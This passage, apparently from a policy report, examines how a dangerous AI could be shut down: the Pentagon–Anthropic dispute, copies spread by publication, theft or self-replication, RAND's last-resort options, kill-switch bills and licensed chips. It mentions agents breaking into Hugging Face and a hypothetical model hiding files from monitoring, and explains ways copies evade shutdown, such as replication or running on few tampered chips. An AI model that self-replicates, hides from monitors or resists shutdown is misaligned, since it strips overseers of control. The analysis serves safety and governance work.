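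The Pentagon complained about exactly this sort of switch, so it would probably object to chips that need an outside party's permission to keep running. But it may have feared Anthropic less than it claimed. In the month before the formal designation, Hegseth threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. The day after the designation, Michael emailed the company to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

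### Seven months to replace one supplier

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude quickly. On the day of Trump's order, the agency that runs the government's shared AI service suspended all Anthropic models, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. By the end of the following week, the Treasury's systems no longer offered it. These agencies controlled their own staff's access, so they did not need Anthropic's help. Most of their work could presumably go on without Claude.

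The Pentagon took far longer. On 5 March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems, which would have meant 1 September. In June Michael said the department was about two-thirds of the way through moving to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk. By then OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were replacing Anthropic's on classified networks, and the deadline to finish was 29 September. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reports that a government lawyer gave the date as 30 September. Either date is about seven months after the original order.

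A court ruling may explain part of the delay. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the orders against Anthropic, although she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary means. The Pentagon could presumably have turned Claude off in a day if it had been willing to do without it, but it spent the months finding and installing substitutes.

The Pentagon also had urgent uses for the model. Built In reports that it used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, before the February order. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington cited "an active military conflict" and called the technology at issue vital when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Claude thus stayed on some military systems during a conflict, months after the president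 ordered agencies to stop using it.

In April, while the Pentagon was replacing Claude, the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model offered for cyber defence. The government was evidently willing to adopt a model it believed to be uniquely useful, even while campaigning to expel the company that made it.

### What the courts decided

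On 27 August Judge Lin ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had read the law on supply chain risks too broadly. She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It had already appealed against her temporary order in March, but both sides asked the court to pause that appeal until a related case in Washington was decided.

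That case concerned a separate designation, which was made under a different law and remained in force. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) reported that Michael posted a week after Judge Lin's ruling that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld this separate designation by two votes to one.

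The two courts considered different kinds of control. Judge Lin dealt with a law about sabotage by an adversary, and found no sign that Anthropic would attempt it or could interfere with a running model. The law in the Washington case also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority applied this to restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but held that the law depends on what the company does rather than why.

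A developer can shape which requests a model will refuse before the model runs somewhere the developer can't reach. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The tendency to refuse is part of the model's weights, so it persists on any network where the model runs. It can prevent particular uses, but it doesn't give the developer a way to stop the model later if it turns out to be dangerous in some other way.

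On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

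### How far one owner's order reaches

A company that controls all access to its model can withdraw it worldwide in an evening, without any customer's agreement. It can restore the model almost as easily, so the model stays off only as long as the company, or someone with power over the company, wants it off.

Centralised hosting also lets anyone who can command the owner cut off many users at once. The government sent Anthropic one letter, and users in many countries lost access to Fable 5. The same letter would work equally well in a real emergency or a political quarrel, and the owner may have to obey before it can find out which it is.

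Hosting tends to become less centralised as a model becomes more useful. Customers with the most sensitive work, such as the armed forces, want the model on networks that outsiders can't reach, both for secrecy and so that nobody else can turn it off. A developer that agrees gains an important customer but can no longer stop those copies itself. If a serious fault were then discovered, the developer could withdraw the public version within hours, but it would have to persuade the armed forces to give up theirs, perhaps in the middle of a war and before they had a replacement.

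## Stopping a model whose copies are in many hands

Anthropic could not switch off the Pentagon's copies of Claude, but it knew who had them and whom to contact. When strangers have copies, the developer may not know how many there are. Copies end up outside one owner's control in four main ways: the owner publishes the weights, somebody steals them, the system copies itself, or independent owners pool their computers to train or run a model together.

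### How copies leave one owner's reach

A developer can't recall published weights, and running them takes far less hardware than training did. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

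Kryś and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that running many copies still requires a data centre. Barnett is less reassured, because he thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely run on a cluster too small for governments to monitor. Who is right depends on the kind of harm. Defrauding millions of people at once requires thousands of copies, and so a data centre, but one copy may be enough to produce a single weapon design, given enough time.

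Theft usually creates fewer copies than publication, because a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it from everyone else. But the original owner may not know that the stolen copy exists. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND research which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without their own government's help.

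The possibility of hidden copies also weakens any promise to delete a model. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, so a developer could secretly keep a copy much more easily than an outsider could steal one. Barnett concludes that even an honest developer might be unable to prove to a rival government that no copies remain, and calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He therefore wants governments to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

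A system might also spread by itself. In 2024 Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR published a threat model, an account of how a particular harm could happen, for what they call rogue replication. Barnett, citing their work, says such a system would need to be able to run without human help, acquire computers, copy its weights to them, and adapt when people try to shut it down. He notes that some systems with these abilities might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were a milder case, because they depended on models that OpenAI was running and could stop.

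In joint training, no single owner has control even at the start. By mid-2025 two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had trained models with about 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links. At two bytes per weight, such a model is 20 gigabytes, about a fiftieth the size of the top open models. The jointly trained models also did worse on tests than others of similar size. Kryś and colleagues estimated that start-ups working on joint training had raised about $145 million in total. They expect the biggest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any method that works.

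Even if a model never leaves its owner, others will before long be able to train one that is equally capable. Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, and the estimates that Barnett collects range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, others could train its equal on 100 chips in a little over six years at the slow rate, or in less than two years at the fast one. Keeping the weights secret therefore delays others, but by a very uncertain amount of time.

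### The last copies

Suppose that 500 people each run a copy of a dangerous model, and that the authorities have a 99% chance of removing each copy, independently of the others. On average they miss $500 \times 0.01 = 5$ copies. The chance that they miss none is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

or about 0.7%. For a 90% chance of removing all 500, they would need to succeed with each copy about 99.98% of the time.

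If the model can copy itself and the five survivors double every week, there are 500 copies again after $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ weeks. If the authorities search again after one week, there would be ten copies, and an equally good search would have a 90% chance of removing them all. But the second search would probably be worse, because the copies that survived the first tend to be the hardest to find. The number of copies keeps falling as long as each weekly search removes more than half of them. If the searches remove less than half, the number grows until the copies run short of computers or money.

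The assumption that matters most here is that each copy is stopped independently of the others. Suppose instead that the 500 copies run in ten companies' clouds, fifty in each, and that each company has a 99% chance of obeying an order to stop them. The average number of copies left running is still five, but the chance of stopping them all rises from 0.7% to $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. If a company disobeys, its fifty copies keep running, though the authorities know where they are.

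Other shared suppliers help in the same way. A few factories make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips, and cutting off sales would limit how far copies could multiply. Payment companies could freeze the accounts that pay for rented computers. These measures do little against someone who already owns enough chips, though. Barnett also warns that the number of untracked chips matters as well as their share. If the world had 10 million AI chips and governments could account for 99% of them, the other 100,000 could run 10,000 copies at ten chips each.

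### What makes a system hard to unplug

The number of owners is only one obstacle to shutting down a model. Oliver Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* describes six properties that make a system hard to shut down. Each is a matter of degree, and enough of any one may make shutdown hard.

Rapidity and imperceptibility both leave people too little time. A system has rapidity if it becomes powerful faster than anyone can respond, and imperceptibility if people don't notice its power or its harmful aims until too late. Replication can combine both, because steady doubling looks harmless at first. If the number of copies doubles every week, a single copy becomes 2,048 in eleven weeks.

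People have to act in more places to stop a system that is robust or expansionist. A robust system keeps working when parts of it fail, and an expansionist one copies itself or grows by taking over more resources. Engineers deliberately make systems robust by trying to remove all single points of failure, meaning any part whose loss would stop the whole service. An off switch that works everywhere at once is such a part. Sourbut says it is unclear how to reduce this problem.

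The last two, dependence and defence, give people reasons to leave the system alone. When people depend on a system, shutting it down would damage other things they value, so some of them will fight the shutdown. Defence covers anything that can deter or defeat a shutdown attempt, including weapons, hacking, propaganda and legal protection. Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble first, and thought emotional attachment might matter as much as economic need. The protests over GPT-4o suggest he was right about attachment.

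A centrally hosted model can have most of these properties too. If hospitals rely on it, they will object to a shutdown whether one company runs it or a thousand do. Central ownership mainly reduces robustness and expansionism, because a single owner can usually find the copies and forbid new ones. It does little to reduce dependence, and may increase it if everyone relies on the same supplier.

### A network that pays people to keep it running

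Alexander Long works at Pluralis Research, a start-up that is developing decentralised training. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes a network that gives people part-ownership of a shared model in proportion to the computing they contribute. The network would split the model's weights among its members' computers so that nobody ever had the whole model. This is meant to protect the members' income, because if anyone could take the full weights, they could run the model more cheaply in an ordinary data centre, and there would be little reason to join the network.

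Payment matters because volunteers supply too little computing power. Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers for medical research, peaked in March 2020 at about 1.2 exaflops, or 1.2 billion billion calculations a second. The chips that Meta alone planned to buy by the end of 2024 could do about 350 exaflops. Bitcoin, which pays people for computing, drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what Meta's chips would draw at full power. Long infers that a paid network could outgrow any single company. The comparison favours paid networks, since machines built for Bitcoin cannot train AI models and the companies are growing too. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest training runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

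Long calls the inability to halt such a model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the core risk of his own proposal. The model keeps running as long as enough computers stay in the network to hold it. Members earn more when the model works better, so they have less reason to leave. Stopping it would also require newcomers to turn down a profitable place in the network. The model might even persuade people to add more computers, and it would not need to be conscious to do so.

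Each member has less incentive to stop than the company in the threshold model. A member who leaves loses all their income from the network but prevents almost none of the danger, because the other members carry on. Even a member who thinks a disaster is likely has little selfish reason to leave first.

However, a mass departure could stop the network even if some members stayed. Suppose the network splits the model into 50 pieces and ten members hold each piece. If half of the members leave at random, the model probably survives, because there is about a 95% chance that every piece still has at least one holder. If 90% leave, each piece has only a 65% chance of surviving, and the chance that all 50 do is less than one in a billion. A departure that large would work if it happened before the network copied the endangered pieces to other members. It would not stop a model with open weights,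 because anyone who has the whole file can keep running the model alone.

Outsiders might also be able to sabotage a dangerous model during training. If the network checks only some of its members' work, a government could join and deliberately contribute bad work, at great expense. Cheap and nearly perfect checking would prevent this. Sabotage would also not affect a model that has finished training, and Long thinks that physically disrupting communications might then be the only option left.

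### RAND's last resorts

Vermeer, the RAND scientist who told Hall that a worldwide switch was almost impossible, has studied how the United States could respond to an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the government. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) covers three measures that could have global reach and that the country might be able to take alone and at short notice. It leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would be preferable wherever the authorities know where the copies are.

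The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. But the pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Buildings also weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding cuts its strength to about a tenth. Many data centres might therefore survive while people lose the power grids and communications they would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and strike back.

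Shutting down the internet would hinder an AI from spreading and its copies from working together. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- Disrupt routing, the system by which networks tell one another where to send data. This would require control of nearly all of the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States.
- Shut down the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its central servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be the most practical route. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but a capable AI might not need the names.
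- Disconnect the cables and the buildings where networks meet. There are over 600 active or planned undersea cables and more than a thousand of these buildings. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest buildings and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but the rest would find other paths.

Any of these would also disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control, factories and armed forces. The AI would still be on the computers it already occupied, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

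The third option is to send other software after the AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the AI needs. Another kind would hunt the AI down and delete it. The hunter might be able to use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computers it had seized. But people might not be able to control a hunter with enough freedom to win, and the vermin would clog computers that hospitals and companies also use. A kill switch would make the vermin easier to remove, though the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

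Vermeer thinks the software options are relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. He suggests they could be combined in a layered defence with an internet shutdown and, as a last resort, nuclear explosions. The layers could interfere with each other, since a hunter program that spreads over the internet would be much less useful once the internet was down. He concludes that no existing technical tool is likely to be reliable, and that governments should prepare joint responses before a crisis and put most of their effort into preventing one.

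A government would also need to find out who was behind an attack. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials advising the president after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded. If officials wrongly blamed a rival state, they might lose the help of a government whose data centres held many of the copies.

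### Four kinds of deployment compared

The table compares four ways of running a model. The speeds are rough judgements of how long it would take to stop the model once somebody had decided to.

| Deployment | Who can order a stop | How fast | What may survive | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised, at one site | The owner, or a government with authority over it | Minutes to hours | Stored weights, stolen copies | The owner and whoever can command it |
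| Distributed over many sites, one owner | The owner, sometimes with help from data centre companies and foreign governments | Hours to days | Forgotten copies, and sites whose hosts refuse | The owner, and to some extent the hosts |
| Decentralised network | Nobody alone; enough members have to leave | Unknown, perhaps never | The whole model, if someone still holds every piece | Members, in proportion to the computers they supply |
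| Open weights | Each operator for its own copy; clouds and governments for copies they can find | Hours in a cooperative cloud; months or never elsewhere | Every downloaded file and hidden copy | Anyone with suitable computers, especially those with many |

A centralised model becomes an open one once somebody publishes its weights, and nobody can reliably reverse this. An open model can become centralised in practice, even though its weights remain public. If almost everyone uses it through the same three cloud providers, those companies can stop most of its use within hours.

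### One owner or many

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make AGI development safer if the US government puts all of it into one project. She takes no position on whether the government should do so. Many of her answers work only because such a project would have a single chain of command. For example, its leaders could set one list of dangers that would trigger a pause, without worrying that a less careful company would overtake them.

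Under her plan, even a junior member of the technical staff could stop a training run by contacting one designated person. Keeping it stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people. The staff member might have to justify the pause in writing within an hour, and if the threat seemed credible, the question would reach the project's board within several more hours. The board would decide whether to resume only after the technical teams had made a case that resuming was safe. The president could also order a halt. No comparable procedure could stop a model once 500 strangers had its weights.

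The plan depends less on one person's judgement, since people at both the top and the bottom can call a halt. But the same few people still decide whether to restart. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that fear of foreign adversaries could tempt the project to accept some risk of catastrophe, and that organisations tend to favour people who make less cautious assessments. A single project also has more to lose from stopping than any one of several companies, especially if it expects a decisive strategic advantage.

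Suppose a single controller has only a 30% chance of shutting down a dangerous model. Spreading the model among ten independent owners would improve the chance of a complete shutdown only if each owner were more than 89% likely to shut down their copy, because $0.89^{10} \approx 0.3$. With 500 owners, each would have to be more than 99.8% likely to do so. If any surviving copy could do great harm, a single controller who is fairly reluctant to shut the model down is therefore safer than a large number of owners who are mostly responsible.

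The case for openness starts from a different danger, that the controller itself will do harm. Long argues that if most schools come to use AI tutors built on a few companies' models, those companies will influence what a generation believes, through training methods they keep secret. Smaller countries would have to use models designed abroad, under rules their own citizens never voted for. Kryś and colleagues also see widely shared AI as a possible protection against the loss of economic and political power. If one government uses a powerful model to oppress people, a comparable model in other hands, which that government cannot switch off, may help a great deal.

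Long also argues that decentralised development would be safer overall, because everyone could see the training data and methods, and because cooperation would replace the race between companies. The first reason is only partly convincing. As Sourbut notes, researchers can't yet read a model's aims from its weights, so people could know how a model was trained and still not know what it will do. Cooperation might not replace the race, because rival networks could compete just as companies do. Large companies could also join a network with their own data centres and, since influence depends on computing power, might end up running it.

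According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the political scientist Milton Mueller calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. His objection is strongest if dangerous models can run on ordinary computers, and weaker while the most capable models still depend on rare chips in large data centres, which governments can watch without inspecting every laptop. For models well behind the best, Kryś and colleagues suggest that intervention may be unnecessary if defences are good enough, and the benefits of openness probably outweigh the risks.

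Publishing a model can't be undone, and this should count heavily against publishing the most dangerous ones. A government that keeps a model closed by mistake can still publish it next year. But concentrated power can also become permanent, if the controller uses the time before publication to make itself impossible to challenge.

Many of the benefits of openness do not require everyone to have the weights. Barnett suggests that governments restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and promote access through large clouds, so that many people could use powerful hardware that stays in a few places. Outside experts could inspect the training records, and several countries could share the decision to stop a model. Users would still depend on the host and could lose the model overnight, as Claude Fable 5's users did in June. Having their own copies of the weights would be the surest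 protection against that, but a dangerous model is hard to recall when many people have copies.

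## Shutdown ordered or forced from outside

If the controller of a dangerous system won't shut it down, somebody else has to. A government can order the shutdown, chip makers can build processors that keep working only while an outside body permits it, and a rival state can attack the data centre. A legal order relies on the controller to carry it out, whereas an attack doesn't need the controller's cooperation.

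### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down its AI. It covers companies that run a powerful system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as powerful if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

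A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department's cybersecurity agency would write the detailed rules within 90 days and update them every year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government would not get its own shutdown control or direct access to developers' servers.

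The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and after determining that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- The system, or somebody else, sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
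- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The agency would consider measures ranging from slowing the system down or disabling one capability to a full shutdown. It would also consider moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The company would have to preserve the weights, so the bill provides for the kind of shutdown that is easiest to reverse. The bill does not specify how long an order would last or what the company would have to show before restarting.

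A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The company in the threshold model kept $5 billion a year from its system, or about $13.7 million a day, so a $20 million daily fine would exceed what it gained by continuing to run the system. If the system became ten times as valuable, the same fine would take only about 15% of the gain. The government could then ask a court to enforce the order, but that takes time.

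On 26 November, Representative Ted Lieu's kill-switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. In September the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's attempt to speed up a kill-switch bill (Mark, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*, 2026). That month, sources told Gold that a different Senate bill was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Lieu's prospects may improve next year, since he joins the House leadership in January and Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

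### A hosted model and a downloaded one

Suppose a company hosts a leading model on its own computers and in three clouds, and staff discover that the model has been hiding files from the monitoring software. This would count as an incident even though nobody has been harmed. Homeland Security could order the company to restrict the model and then to shut it down. It could also send an order directly to a cloud company that earned at least $500 million from offering the model. What would happen to copies on military networks is less clear. The bill requires a company to be able to shut down its system, but Anthropic had no way to shut down the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

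The bill might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast notes that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a "controlled environment", and the government could reply that the agents had left that environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define.

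This is awkward for Lieu, who said in August that Congress had to pass the bill this year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The timing may explain the gap, since the draft is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack and a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

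The bill covers much less when a model's weights are open. It would probably not cover a developer that publishes the weights but runs no service, or someone who downloads them and runs the model privately. It would cover a large cloud service that earned enough from the model, but not 100 smaller services earning $10 million each, even though together they would earn $1 billion.

A company that hosts a model and also publishes its weights could shut down only its own service. If the regulator took the duty to be able to "shut down such technology" literally, the company could not comply once anyone had downloaded the weights. That reading might therefore effectively ban publishing the weights of the most powerful commercial models. The agency would have to consider how companies release weights when it updates the definitions, so the effect on these companies depends largely on rules that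 nobody has written yet.

The $100 million limit will also cover fewer models of a given ability over time. At the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, a model that costs $100 million to train this year would cost about $33 million next year. The agency could adjust the definition each year, but it could not recall weights already published.

### Britain's last-resort powers

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), moved by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would allow a minister to order a data centre, or AI systems in it, to be shut down. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

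This approach would apply regardless of who made the model or how little it earned. It would cover an open model running in a British data centre, but not the same model running in Ireland. The minister could also act on a risk of catastrophe, before anyone had died.

The amendment covers emergency drills and restarting better than the American bill does. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could reopen only once they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel certain enforcement measures or award compensation.

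Sobel told the Commons that the power would also cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). This is doubtful because the wording covers AI systems made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, and a company might keep its most dangerous model to itself.

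The Commons had not considered Sobel's amendment by 3 June. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords as a last resort. The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available or were developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a good argument against relying on a British switch to prevent superintelligence, but it is much weaker if the dangerous copies are in Britain, because cutting the power would stop them whatever happened abroad.

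In October the government proposed a clause of its own that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Inspections could help a government learn of a danger in time, but it would need a separate power to stop the system.

### Would a legal switch do any good?

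In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, when they might otherwise have competed on safety.

His point about speed applies mainly to the emergency order. Officials would have to learn of the incident, which the company has up to 15 days to report, then consult two other parts of government and write to the company. But the law would also require companies to have a working switch, which they could use themselves within minutes. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, said that no law currently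 guarantees that companies can shut their systems down. OpenAI needed nine days in July to find the last running version of one model, so he is probably right that companies can't simply be trusted to have the means to shut their systems down.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was open to mandatory switches when he spoke to the BBC in September. He called them "the kind of thing society is going to want to know" about and might eventually want rules on, according to *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*. Someone outside the company has to test a switch for the public to know whether it works. The American bill would require an audit after a shutdown order, too late to prevent the harm from a failed switch, but no regular tests beforehand. The exercises in the British amendment would come closer to what Clark described.

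*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that it is dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill answers the first two questions fairly well, but it is less clear about when a shutdown would be justified. Read literally, "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator" could cover a customer-service agent that keeps offering refunds against its instructions. Nobody would shut down a leading model over refunds, and the order has to be proportionate, but the Secretary decides what is proportionate and a court may not review that decision for weeks.

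An order to one company may also fail to stop an agent whose program can switch to another company's model. Stopping it might require orders to several companies. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, pointed out in the same article as Clark that the program could eventually switch to a Chinese model, which American orders don't reach. The ability to switch matters less if the danger comes from an ability that only one model has.

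### Chips that need permission to run

A chip licence would take the decision to keep running out of the controller's hands. The Center for a New American Security's 2024 "operating license", which Axios called the "proposed ultimate kill switch", belongs to this family. One version would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number, a counter and a key for checking digital signatures. A regulator keeps the matching secret key, which is needed to make those signatures.
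2. The regulator sends a signed licence that lets one particular chip do a set amount of work.
3. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the licence is for this chip and that it has not used the same licence before.
4. The counter falls as the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip stops unless it has received a new licence.

In another 2024 report, academic researchers suggested that a chip with an expired licence could merely slow down, according to Slashdot. In later work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and others add a separate processor that checks what the chip is doing against agreed rules. For instance, the rules could limit the size of a training run, and the parties could update them without replacing the chip.

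If a licence limits how much work a chip can do, the owner can't cheat by setting the chip's clock back. But this limits the total amount of computing, not how long a system can keep running. Suppose 10,000 chips each have one day's work left when the regulator refuses to renew their licences. The owner could run a single copy of the system on ten chips at a time and keep it going for 1,000 days. A shutdown therefore also needs licences that expire after a fixed time, and a clock that the owner can't alter.

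### What happens when people disagree

Five governments could share control of the licence, with each holding one key. If renewal required four of the five signatures, any two governments could stop the system by refusing to sign, whereas if the system ran by default and a stop order required four signatures, any two could keep it running.

Suppose that in a real emergency each government independently has a 60% chance of wanting to stop. The chance that at least two refuse to renew is 91%, while the chance that at least four sign a stop order is 34%. If each has a 5% chance of wanting to stop in a false alarm, the renewal rule shuts the system down about 2.3% of the time and the stop-order rule about 0.003% of the time.

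| What happens | Renewal needs 4 of 5 | Stopping needs 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two governments refuse to sign | The system stops | The system keeps running |
| The data centre loses contact | The system stops when its licence runs out | The system keeps running |
| A thief copies four keys | The thief can keep it running | The thief can stop it |
| Someone destroys two keys | The system stops | Nobody can order a stop |

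Feldgoise and colleagues mention that refineries and chemical plants already have emergency shutdown systems, which halt processes when conditions become hazardous. Renewal goes further, because the AI system stops unless someone renews its permission to run. That suits a training run, where a needless stop mostly wastes time and money, but it suits an AI that controls a hospital's equipment much less well, unless the hospital has a backup.

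A renewal rule also helps with the commitment problem between a leading state and its rivals, since the leader can't keep its system running just by ignoring a stop order. The rule works only while the leader depends on chips that enforce the licence.

### Old chips, tampering and stolen keys

Chips that companies have already bought need no licence. In 2024 Petrie proposed adding a simple form of licensing to some existing chips by updating their built-in software, but owners can refuse the update. Old chips will become a smaller share of the total as companies buy new ones, but they may not become less dangerous. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, chips that still work after three years can do 27 times as much useful training as before.

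The owner also has the chips in its own building, so it can try to tamper with them. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a proposal for chips that disable themselves if somebody tries to modify them. Even imperfect protection could stop a large project. If it cost $10,000 to break the lock on each chip, unlocking 100,000 chips would cost a billion dollars. Unlocking the ten chips needed to run one copy of a finished model would cost only $100,000, so a chip licence is much better at preventing large training runs than at stopping the last copies of a model.

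Stealing the keys might be easier than breaking the chips. According to the academic report quoted by Slashdot, criminals could target a badly designed switch. Sharing the keys among five governments makes theft harder, but only if the governments store them differently. If all five use the same equipment, one flaw may expose every key. A mistake in the chip's checking software could be worse, because an attacker would then not need the keys.

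Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say so, since foreign customers are unlikely to want a chip that Washington can turn off. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market.

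The objection is strongest against a secret switch controlled by one government. A publicly documented licence with shared keys would be easier to trust. Under a renewal rule, a thief with the keys could not use them to send a shutdown command, but could keep a forbidden system running. Anyone who blocked renewals for long enough could also halt thousands of data centres. Longer licences would give people more time to restore the service, but would also let a dangerous system run for longer.

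### Sabotage by a rival state

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a way to stop a system without needing the owner's agreement or special chips. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. Hendrycks discussed it soon afterwards with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025).

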